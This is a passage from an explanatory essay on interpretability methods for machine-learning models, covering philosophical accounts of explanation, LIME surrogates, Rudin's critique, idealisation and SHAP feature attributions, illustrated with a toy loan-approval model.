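The rule still seems to be the better explanation, partly because it is shorter. If the lender recorded 17 more yes/no features that made no difference, the table would grow to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, while the rule would stay the same. A reader could also see immediately from the rule that the 17 features don't matter, but would have to compare a great many rows to learn this from the table.

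The philosopher Philip Kitcher based his account of explanation on this sort of economy. On his view, we explain things by deriving the most facts from the fewest patterns of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, an older version of the same entry, objects that economy isn't enough for an explanation. Suppose we know how strongly the results of each of ten intelligence tests depend on a single statistical factor. From these ten numbers we can derive all 45 correlations between pairs of tests, but we may still have no idea what causes people to do well on them. This objection applies less to the loan rule, which tells us what the model would do with any input, rather than summarising patterns in data about people.

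An explanation can also be made to look simpler by defining a new word. Hempel and Oppenheim define "ferple" as anything that is either an apple in the basket or a sample of ferric oxide, which lets them write the short, law-like sentence "Everything that is ferple is red". A lender could likewise define a "prime" applicant as one with any of the three inputs that lead to approval. "The model approves only prime applicants" is shorter than the real rule, but only because the approved inputs are now listed in the definition of "prime". The length of an explanation therefore means little unless we fix the vocabulary in advance, for example by allowing only feature names and words such as "and", "or" and "not".

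### Hexed salt

A law can be true, general and brief, and still include an irrelevant condition. In an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this salt will dissolve. The deduction is sound, but the hex has no effect on whether the salt dissolves. In Wesley Salmon's version, a man named John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does this becomes pregnant, so Jones won't either.

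It is easy to do the same with the loan model. "The model refuses every home owner with a bad record" is true, and it implies that the model refuses the applicant (1, 0, 1). But she might conclude that owning a home counted against her, even though the model would also have refused her if she didn't own one.

Erasmus and colleagues reply that a deductive explanation with irrelevant premises is worse but still an explanation. In their example, if we add a claim about hexed salt to the law that all salt dissolves, the original deduction still works, so there is still an explanation. If we instead replaced the law with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", the explanation would fail, but only because this claim is false.

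This reply doesn't cover Kyburg's case, where the only law is "All hexed salt dissolves". That law is true and the deduction needs it, but nobody has stated the general law that all salt dissolves. The statement about home owners is of the same kind. Defenders of the deductive account could call it a bad explanation of the refusal, but most people would probably say it isn't an explanation at all. Either way, the applicant needs a statement without the irrelevant part, so the account must include a test of relevance.

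Under Salmon's statistical test, a factor is relevant to an outcome within a group if adding it changes the outcome's probability in that group. Taking the pill changes the probability of pregnancy among women but not among men, for whom it is zero either way. In the loan model, the relevance of home ownership also depends on the group. The model refuses all inputs with a bad record, whether or not the applicant owns a home, so home ownership is irrelevant in that group. Among inputs with a clean record and no job, owning a home reduces the refusal rate from 100% to 0%.

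Kitcher would instead exclude hexed salt because "All salt dissolves" lets us derive more facts. The Stanford entry points out that this approach excludes too much. It treats a less unifying law as no explanation at all, but Galileo's law of falling bodies still explains things even though Newton's laws unify more. In the loan model, "The model refuses everyone with a bad record" covers four inputs and the full rule covers all eight. If only the more unifying statement could explain, the shorter answer would not explain why the model refused the applicant, which seems wrong, so relevance is a separate condition from generality.

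Salmon's full account has the opposite problem when we apply it to this model. It sorts cases into groups and merges any groups in which the outcome is equally probable. Because each input to the loan model determines its output with certainty, only two groups are left, the three approved inputs and the five refused ones. The applicant (1, 0, 1), with a bad record, is in the same group as (0, 1, 0), with a clean record but neither a job nor a home. To distinguish their refusals, we need a more specific question than "Why did the model refuse this person?"

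### Refused rather than what?

Räz describes an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and notes that such questions can have several meanings. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean "Why did Adam eat it, rather than someone else?", and the answer might be that nobody else was there. It could also mean "Why did he eat the apple, rather than some other food?", and the answer might be that the only other food was pie and he was watching his diet. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made such contrasts central to his theory of explanation. Mittelstadt explains that earlier accounts treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, and that van Fraassen added the context in which somebody asks the question.

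Mittelstadt also quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for answering contrastive questions. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the events that led to the second not happening. For example, to explain why a model approved one applicant rather than another, we should look for a feature that helped the first and that the second lacked.

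The right answer can therefore change with the contrast, even for the same applicant and decision. The applicant (0, 1, 0) could ask any of these questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the model approve my colleague (1, 1, 0) rather than me? | Your colleague has a stable job and you don't |
| Why did it approve my sister (0, 1, 1) rather than me? | Your sister owns a home and you don't |
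| Why did it refuse me rather than approve me? | You have neither a job nor a home, and either would have been enough |
| Why did this model refuse me, when another lender's model, which uses only payment records, approved me? | This model also requires a job or a home |

All four answers are true, but they aren't interchangeable. "You don't have a stable job" doesn't answer the question about the sister, because she doesn't have one either. Räz emphasises that we can compare models as well as inputs, as the last question does.

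A model with more than two outputs allows more than one contrast. If the mammogram network classifies an image as dense, a doctor might ask why it wasn't classified as heterogeneous, or why it wasn't classified as fatty, and the answers might depend on different parts of the image. The complete list of weights contains the information for both answers, but somebody would still have to extract it.

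Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed research on how people explain things to each other and concluded that people ask why one event happened instead of another. According to Mittelstadt, Miller found that people prefer these contrastive explanations, and not only because they are simpler.

Räz doubts that all explanations are contrastive. An applicant may just want to know which input the lender used. The answer, (0, 1, 0), partly explains the refusal, and if she does have a stable job, it also reveals a mistake in the lender's data. Räz adds that a contrast can exclude what needs explaining. If the applicant asks only which changes to her own features would lead to approval, she takes the model for granted, even though she might have good grounds to object to the lender's use of it.

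Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory lets the context determine too much. If the people asking could also choose what counts as relevant, almost any fact could explain any other. Räz accepts that the context can determine which question someone is asking, but not that it can make just any information an answer. When the applicant (0, 1, 0) asks which small changes would get her the loan, the answer depends on the model's outputs for inputs close to hers. The model approves (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so a job or a home would be enough, whatever answer she or the lender would prefer.

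## Simpler models used as explanations, and whether they may be inaccurate

When a model has only eight possible inputs, an applicant can look up the outputs for inputs close to hers. Larger models have too many possible inputs for that, so many tools summarise the outputs with a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box across all inputs or in one region. The surrogate is fitted to the black box's outputs rather than to the correct answers, so it should reproduce the black box's mistakes too. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the black box's.

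*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* contains a formal definition of an explanation as a surrogate. Let *f* be the black box, *A* a region of inputs and *G* a class of possible surrogates. The definition needs two measures:

- the error *L*(*f*, *g*, *A*), which is how badly a surrogate *g* approximates *f* on *A*
- the complexity Ω(*g*), which might be the number of rules in *g* or the depth of a decision tree.

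A surrogate *g* approximates *f* on *A* if *L*(*f*, *g*, *A*) ≤ inf *L*(*f*, *g*′, *A*) + *ε*, where "inf" is the lowest error that surrogates *g*′ in *G* can reach or approach. It is an explanation if its complexity Ω(*g*) is also at most *κ*. For a global explanation, *A* is all inputs relevant to the task, and for a local one it is those within a distance *r* of the input in question.

This definition doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because it compares a surrogate only with others in its class. Suppose *G* contained just "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone". The second is wrong about three of the loan model's eight inputs, but it is the better of the two, so it would count as an explanation even with *ε* = 0. To exclude it, we would have to limit the error itself or make sure that *G* contains a surrogate that fits well.

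### How LIME works

The definition generalises a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for explaining single predictions. LIME first describes the input *x* by components that people can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then takes four steps:

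1. Perturb the input, by making thousands of variants with randomly chosen components removed. For an image, this means greying out some of the patches.
2. Query the black box with each variant *z* and record the output *f*(*z*).
3. Weight each variant by its nearness to the original, using π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²). *D* is the distance from *x*, and the width *σ* determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
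4. Fit a simple model *g* to the weighted results. This is usually a weighted sum of at most *K* components.

In symbols, LIME looks for

argmin over *g* in *G* of *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*),

which means the *g* that makes this total smallest. The error *L* is the sum of π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² over all the variants, where *z*′ lists which components of *z* are present. Ω is infinite if *g* uses more than *K* components, which excludes such models. An exact search would take too long, so LIME first selects *K* components with a standard statistical method and then calculates their weights.

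We can apply the procedure to the loan model for the approved applicant (1, 1, 1). With three features, we can use all eight inputs instead of a random sample. Let *D*² be the number of features removed, and let *g* be a weighted sum of all three features plus a constant.

| Width *σ* | Job | Payment record | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| So large that all inputs count equally | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
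| 1 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The first row contains the average effects from the previous section. As *σ* shrinks, the numbers approach 0, 1 and 0, which are the drops in output when this applicant loses each feature alone. Reducing the width therefore shifts the explanation from global towards local, although the output looks like the same kind of list each time.

### How the region changes the explanation

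The effect is easier to see with a single numerical input. Let *f*(*x*) = 1 when *x* is above 0, and *f*(*x*) = 0 otherwise. We explain the output at *x* = 0.5 by fitting a straight line to all points within a chosen distance of 0.5, weighted equally.

With a half-width of 0.4, the region runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the output is 1 throughout, so the best line has a slope of 0. With a half-width of 1, the region runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and includes the jump at 0. The slope of the best line is the covariance of *x* and *f*(*x*) divided by the variance of *x*, which is 0.1875 ÷ (1/3) = 0.5625.

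For any half-width *h* above 0.5, the slope is 3(*h*² − 0.25)/(4*h*³). It rises to about 0.58 when *h* is 0.87, then falls towards 0 as the region grows. By choosing *h*, we could report any slope from 0 to 0.58 for the same model and input.

Each slope supports a true statement but is easy to misread. The flat line fits perfectly, so changing *x* by up to 0.4 leaves the output at 1. But *x* still matters, because the output changes when *x* drops to 0. The slope of 0.5625 belongs to the best-fitting line between −0.5 and 1.5. More loosely, it means that larger values of *x* in this range tend to get the output 1. It doesn't mean that each extra unit of *x* adds about 0.56 to the output, which never happens because the output can only stay the same or jump by 1.

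We therefore can't tell exactly what a surrogate's numbers mean until we know the region. LIME's random sampling adds uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines, but Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples. More samples would not remove the dependence on the region, since the two slopes above come from exact calculations without sampling.

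A straight line is also a poor choice for this model, because the rule "1 if *x* is above 0" is just as simple and has no error. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even close to the input. The components used in an explanation can be unsuitable too. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the sampled variants and showing users the result.

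### Tests of LIME

To check whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models they could read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to ten features per prediction. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. This is good evidence that LIME can identify important features, but the test did not cover how the models used those features, and it did not include models too complicated to read.

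LIME also exposed a bad classifier that had distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy in ordinary testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about religion and atheism, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0%.

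In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the images. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

A rough surrogate was good enough for these purposes because it only had to suggest a hypothesis to test. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can test it on images of wolves without snow. People who receive an explanation of a decision about themselves usually can't test it, so they depend much more on its accuracy.

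### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that nobody should rely on such explanations when the stakes are high. Her argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that imitates it.
2. The imitation either agrees with the black box on every input or disagrees on some.
3. If it always agrees, the black box is unnecessary, because the imitation could replace it.
4. If it sometimes disagrees, we cannot trust the imitation, so we cannot trust the black box either.

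She concludes that we should use readable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that shares its main title with Molnar's textbook, describes her proposal that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, a black box be allowed only if its user can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

The third premise is plausible for a surrogate of the whole model, but not for a local one. The flat line matches *f* everywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, but it couldn't replace *f* because it gives the wrong output for every *x* at or below 0.

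In support of the fourth premise, Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and we can't know whether a given explanation is one of them. But sometimes we can know. For example, we can safely apply the rule "approve when the payment record is clean" to anyone with a job or a home. Anyone who can query the black box can also compare its output with the surrogate's for a particular applicant.

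Average fidelity doesn't show where a surrogate's errors are, however, and they may be concentrated in the cases that matter most. If the line with slope 0.5625 predicts 1 whenever its value is above 0.5, it agrees with *f* on about 97% of the region, but all its errors lie between 0 and 0.056, beside the point where the output changes. Afroogh and colleagues note that surrogates tend to be less accurate near such boundaries, which is where the non-obvious cases are. So the fourth premise is too strong as a general rule, but it is right about a surrogate for which only average fidelity is reported.

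Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can predict a black box's outputs well while using completely different features. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has studied, both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could be fairly accurate with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She argues that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history.

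If a model never receives a person's race, a rule about race describes how the model's outputs are distributed in a population, not how they relate to its inputs. The rule may still be very important to someone investigating discrimination.

To solve the problem, Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. These terms suit the slope of 0.5625, which is true only as a trend, but they are too weak for the flat line, which describes exactly what the model does for every input in its region.

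Her policy also depends on how often a readable model is good enough. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. She concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make those models partly readable without losing accuracy. If no readable model performs as well, the choice is between an imperfect explanation and no explanation.

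### False models in science

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) responds to an argument against surrogates that it calls the "rationalization objection". The argument has three premises: surrogates compute a different function from the black box, they are imperfectly faithful to it, and a model with both defects probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two but rejects the third, because science often explains things with idealised models that are false, and these provide understanding despite having the same defects.

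The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume, temperature and quantity of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. They do, and the more complicated van der Waals equation accounts for this. But the simpler law is close to the truth in many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. Biologists use a less realistic model to explain why vampire bats share food with bats that failed to feed. It treats sharing as a repeated game between two bats in an infinitely large population that reproduces asexually.

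Fleisher names three ways such falsehoods can help, and finds all three in LIME. They make the model simple enough to follow. They indicate which factors make no difference, as the gas law does by setting the effect of interactions to zero and LIME does by greying out parts of an image. They also focus attention on one pattern among many.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that inaccuracy alone disqualifies a surrogate, but the comparison with the gas law also shows what LIME lacks. Physicists know in which conditions the law works, and they can show that the terms it leaves out become negligible there. They can therefore use the false model to conclude, correctly, that interactions hardly affect the pressure in those conditions. For a picture of a cat, the corresponding conclusion is that the greyed-out parts hardly affect the classification, but LIME greys them out whether or not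 that is true. Fleisher accepts that the three signs are fallible and count only when a model is otherwise successful, so each surrogate still needs its own test of fidelity.

### When a simplification misleads

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for such tests and contrasts the gas law with a simplification that failed. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption was false about something that made a difference, and it put too much of the blame on farms.

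On the philosophical account Sullivan adopts, a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. She derives three possible tests for surrogates:

- The surrogate gives the same output as the black box for every input.
- If we remove any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, alone or together, the black box's output stays the same.
- One of these conditions holds with at least a certain probability.

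LIME and similar methods fail the first test. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. She knows of no experiment that applies the second test, but suspects these methods would not pass it reliably, because other researchers have built models that fool LIME into hiding the most important feature. The third test may suit developers looking for bugs, but a person affected by a decision probably wants the actual reason, not the most probable one.

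In the loan model, the second test can catch an error that the first steps of checking would miss. For the applicant (1, 1, 1) and a width of 0.5, LIME gives the payment record a weight of 1.00 and the other two features almost none. If we allow only one component, it reports the payment record alone. The model still approves the applicant if we remove either her job or her home, but refuses her if we remove both. The surrogate describes the nearest inputs almost perfectly, yet she would be wrong to conclude from it that her job and home made no difference.

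Sullivan argues that passing such a test isn't enough, because a simplification also has to suit its purpose and audience. Advice on how to get a loan next time can leave out an important feature the applicant can't change, such as her age, but the omission is misleading if the lender presents the advice as the reason for the refusal. Physicists know which parts of the gas law are false, but most people who see a LIME chart don't know that it comes from a linear model.

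One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several techniques together, since they distort the model in different ways. In one study, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP. But someone would still have to decide what to do when the techniques disagree, and several explanations can confuse people. She therefore thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers auditing a model.

### A surrogate that must fit the record

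In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose keeping one surrogate for as long as the black box is in use, and revising it whenever it turns out to be wrong. They take the idea from constructive empiricism, van Fraassen's view of science. On this view, a theory has to agree with all the observations, but it doesn't have to be true about what nobody can observe. Scientists who accept a theory commit themselves to using it and adapting it when new observations conflict with it.

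Müller and colleagues' surrogate must reproduce every recorded output of the black box, whereas LIME tolerates errors. However, the surrogate is not guaranteed to match the black box on inputs that nobody has tried. Müller and colleagues also do not claim that it reveals the black box's real reasoning. They regard it as a store of information from which people can derive explanations for particular questions.

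They tested the idea on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. The surrogate is a set of boxes, each a rule such as "if these measurements lie in these ranges, the network predicts this class". For each abalone, LIME selects up to three important measurements, and an algorithm looks for a box in those dimensions that contains the animal and has the right class. If there isn't one, it extends a box, adds a new one or breaks up a box that gave the wrong class.

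After 4,177 observations, the surrogate had only 20 boxes and matched the network on every observation. Of those observations, 187 (4.5%) had forced an update. The network was right on only 64% of its validation data, so the surrogate had to reproduce many wrong answers.

This avoids the fourth premise of Rudin's dilemma for recorded cases, where the surrogate never disagrees with the network. It also avoids the third premise, because the surrogate can't replace the network. Finding the right box for a new abalone requires running LIME, which has to query the network.

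A surrogate can fit the record perfectly and still be wrong about the model, as the outsider's rule about the loan model showed. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that different surrogates can fit the same outputs using different logic. They use LIME's scores as extra observations to narrow the choice, but those scores depend on LIME's settings, which in this test were the default width of 1.93 and 5,000 variants per abalone. A different width could select different measurements and produce different boxes that might fit the record equally well.

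An auditor can rely completely on the boxes to see how the network classified past batches. But a fish farmer may want to know which measurements would have to change for an abalone to count as ready for harvest, and an animal with those new measurements may not be in the record. The nearest box of another class therefore gives the farmer only a hypothesis, which the farmer can test by querying the network.

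## Scores that divide an output among the inputs

Many tools other than LIME explain an output by dividing it among the inputs. The result is an attribution, a list with one number for each feature, and the numbers add up to the difference between the output and some baseline. LIME's weights need not add up to the output they explain, and their sizes depend on a region that somebody has to choose. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the best-known tool that produces attributions.

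### Shapley values

SHAP borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing what a group of players earns together. Let *v*(*S*) be what a set *S* of players would earn without the others. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in earnings when they join. This credit depends on the order, since a latecomer may find that the others have already earned everything there is to earn. Shapley therefore averaged it over all possible orders. With *n* players, the value of player *i* is

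φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the increase when *i* joins *S*. The first is the share of the *n*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

To apply this to a model, we treat the features as players and let *v*(*S*) be the average output when we know only the features in *S*. Shapley values are the only attribution that satisfies four axioms, which *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) sets out:

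- Completeness (or efficiency): the scores add up to the output minus the baseline *v*(∅), the average output when we know nothing.
- Missingness: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Linearity: if *v* is the sum of two other functions, each score is the sum of the scores for those two functions.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. One condition, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before.

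Lundberg and Lee also show how SHAP relates to LIME. Both can fit a weighted sum to the outputs for different sets of features, but LIME's users choose the weighting by hand, while Lundberg and Lee prove that only one weighting satisfies their conditions. A set of *k* features out of *n* gets the weight (*n* − 1)/[C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)], where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size, and the sum must match *v* exactly for the empty set and the full set. With three features, the other six sets all get a weight of 1/3. Users no longer have to choose LIME's width *σ*, but they still have to decide what it means not to know a feature.

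### The approved applicant

Take the loan model *P* × max(*J*, *H*) and the applicant (1, 1, 1), who has a stable job, a clean payment record and a home. We treat an unknown feature as equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Known features (all equal to 1) | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| *J*, *H*, or both | 1/2 |
| *P* | 3/4 |
| *P* with *J*, *H*, or both | 1 |

The baseline is 3/8 because the model approves three of the eight inputs. The output for this applicant is 1, which leaves 5/8 to divide among the features. We reveal the features in each of the six possible orders and record how much each feature raises the average output.

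| Order | *J* | *P* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J*, *P*, *H* | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *J*, *H*, *P* | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *P*, *J*, *H* | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| *P*, *H*, *J* | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| *H*, *J*, *P* | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| *H*, *P*, *J* | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Average | 1/12 | 11/24 | 1/12 |

The averages add up to 15/24, or 5/8, as completeness requires. The job and the home get equal scores because they affect the model's output in the same way.

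With n features, there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, so the work grows quickly as features are added. SHAP tools therefore either sample some of the sets or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

The payment record's score of 11/24 means that if we reveal this applicant's features in random order, learning her record raises the expected output by 11/24 on average. It doesn't measure how much a bad record would have lowered her output, which is 1. Losing her job would have made no difference, although the job's score is 1/12. The refused applicant (1, 0, 1) gets −11/24 for her record and +1/24 each for her job and home, even though neither can affect the output for anyone with a bad record.

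### Compared with whom?

We could compare the applicant with one particular person instead of averaging over all inputs, and use that person's values for the features we don't know.

| Applicant (1, 1, 1) compared with | *J* | *P* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over all eight inputs | 1/12 | 11/24 | 1/12 |
| (0, 0, 0), who has none of the three | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| (1, 0, 1), who has a bad record | 0 | 1 | 0 |
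| (0, 1, 0), who has only a clean record | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

All four rows are correct. Each is the answer to a different contrastive question, such as "Why did the model approve her rather than (1, 0, 1)?" The first row is the average of eight comparisons, one with each possible input. The payment record gets 1 in three of them, 2/3 in one and 0 in the other four, so its average is (3 + 2/3)/8 = 11/24.

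An attribution is incomplete without its baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them with the scores.

### Two meanings of an absent input

In the loan example, the features were independent of each other, so knowing one did not change the odds for the rest. Real features are often related, and then the scores depend on how we fill in the unknown ones.

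Suppose a model receives an applicant's payment record *P* and postcode *Z*, and outputs *P* regardless of *Z*. In the population, *Z* always equals *P*, and half the people have *P* = *Z* = 1. We want to explain why the output for one of these people is 1 rather than the baseline of 1/2.

| Known features | Average output if we draw the unknown ones independently of the known ones | Average output if we condition on the known ones |
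|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *P* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Z* = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. If we fix *Z* = 1 and draw *P* independently, *P* is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we condition on *Z* = 1, considering only people with that postcode, *P* must be 1.

With independent draws, the payment record gets 1/2 in both orders and the postcode gets nothing. With conditioning, whichever feature comes first gets the full 1/2, so each feature averages 1/4 over the two orders. Researchers call the first kind of score marginal and the second conditional.

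In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use a version of this example to argue for marginal scores. They treat the inputs to an algorithm as causes of its output, and distinguish an applicant's actual features from the values entered into the program. We can enter a different postcode without changing the payment record, however the two are related in the outside world. To measure an input's effect, we should therefore set its value and leave the other inputs distributed as usual. A feature that the model never uses then always gets a score of 0.

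Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations. Because these are difficult to compute, they approximated them by assuming that the features were independent, which gives marginal scores. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was right and should replace the mistaken definition, and they warn against "improving" the software to match that definition. Recent releases of widely used tools default to marginal scores, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

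The main objection to marginal scores is that they depend on impossible inputs. Consider a second model that approves only when *P* and *Z* are both 1. It gives every real applicant the same result as the first model, but its marginal scores are 1/4 and 1/4 rather than 1/2 and 0. The difference comes entirely from the second model's output for a clean record and the wrong postcode, a combination no real applicant has. The conditional scores are 1/4 each for both models. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional scores, warns that marginal scores are known to mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

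Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the right choice of score depends on the purpose, as they explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model never received body mass index (BMI), so BMI's marginal score was 0, but its conditional score was not, because BMI is correlated with features the model did use. Conditional scores could therefore help an investigator find out whether a model relies indirectly on a feature its designers deliberately excluded, although Chen and colleagues note that there are other ways to look for such proxies. Including BMI also lowered the other features' conditional scores, so these scores depend partly on which unused features we list.

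A second test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The first model fitted was a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. For this model, ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. But marginal scores did about as well as those conditional scores when the model was a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

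For lending, Chen and colleagues favour marginal scores. They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional score, and set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. For a linear model, this test is almost guaranteed to favour marginal scores, because a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output changes when we set that feature to its average. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same weakness, since they measure errors against this amount. Still, Chen and colleagues' result shows that conditional scores would be a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

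Marginal scores describe how the function's output depends on the values we enter. Conditional scores also depend on a population, and describe how much learning a person's postcode, for example, would tell us about their output. A refused applicant who asks which inputs counted against her needs marginal scores, while a regulator looking for proxies may need conditional ones.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) develops a way to score related features as a group, which removes some of the conflict. The payment record and postcode together get 1/2 by either method, but we no longer learn which of them the model uses. Ease of understanding may matter too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which analysts found that the clearest variant was one that treats every absent feature as independent, even though it produces the most impossible inputs.

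### Scores and the effects of small changes

Attributions don't reliably predict what would happen if an input changed, although people often use them that way. A positive score for income doesn't necessarily mean that earning more would help, and a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that income doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove both points in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022).

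The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a model that uses only one feature. By completeness, the score must then be the output minus the average output. Suppose there are five equally common monthly incomes, and we want to explain the output for an applicant who earns €3,000.

| Model | €1,000 | €2,000 | €3,000 | €4,000 | €5,000 | Average | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
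| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Income gets the same score in models A and B, but earning €1,000 more would help the applicant in A and harm her in B. Models A, C and D behave identically between €2,000 and €4,000, but their scores for income are positive, negative and zero. We can produce any score by adjusting the outputs for distant incomes, without changing anything near the applicant.

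Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features by assuming that the attribution is also linear. By linear, they mean that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up each feature's effects along the way.

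The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about a model, such as "the output rises with income near this applicant" and "it falls". The specificity of the user's test is its probability of accepting the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of accepting the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Guessing without looking at the attribution gives a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1, for example 0.5 each with a coin toss. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a higher sum.

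The theorem assumes that a feature can take many values, that the baseline includes some values outside the range of interest, and that the model could be any function made of a few joined linear pieces. Neural networks can represent such functions. The theorem does not cover the loan model, whose three features are all yes/no.

This result concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found errors in simple functions and in models trained on real data. For the functions *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve, they show that for suitable baselines the sign of the score at *x* = 1 is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks, picked 20 examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the network's output actually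 changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

The scores in the income table are correct. Income's score of +0.2 in model B means that the applicant's output is 0.2 above average. But some researchers mistakenly use such scores to answer questions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero scores that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel even when its effect is large.

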